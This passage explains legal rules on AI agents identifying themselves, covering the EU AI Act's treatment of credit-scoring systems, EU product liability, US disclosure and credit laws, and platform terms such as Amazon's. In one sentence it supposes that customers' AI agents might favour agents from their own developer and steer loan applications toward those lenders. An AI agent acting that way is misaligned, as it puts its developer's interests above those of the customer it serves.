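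The rules are stricter on the lender's side because the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once those rules apply, the system's provider will have to put its name on the system or its documents and register it in a public database. The customer's agent could then look up who provided the lender's agent, but not the reverse. If customers' agents also favoured agents from their own developer, they might steer applications towards lenders that used them.

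A new EU product liability directive, which covers software, gives victims a way to find out who made a product. If an injured person cannot identify the manufacturer, a distributor that fails to name a responsible company within a month may itself be liable. The directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would not help a customer who was only given a loan on worse terms.

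The United States has no general federal law requiring AI agents to identify themselves. California's bot law applies only to deception of people, so it would not have required Comet to identify itself to Amazon's servers. Utah requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. Federal credit law requires lenders to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. If a lender turned someone down because of the model her agent used, the lender might have to tell her, but its staff would first have to notice that this was the reason.

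For now, an agent's duty to identify itself to a website comes mostly from the website's own terms. Amazon, for example, told users of Muse that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating its Conditions of Use, to which its customers had agreed. A platform could write role-based disclosure into its terms in the same way, by requiring every agent to carry a credential and forbidding lenders to ask for the identity sealed inside it.
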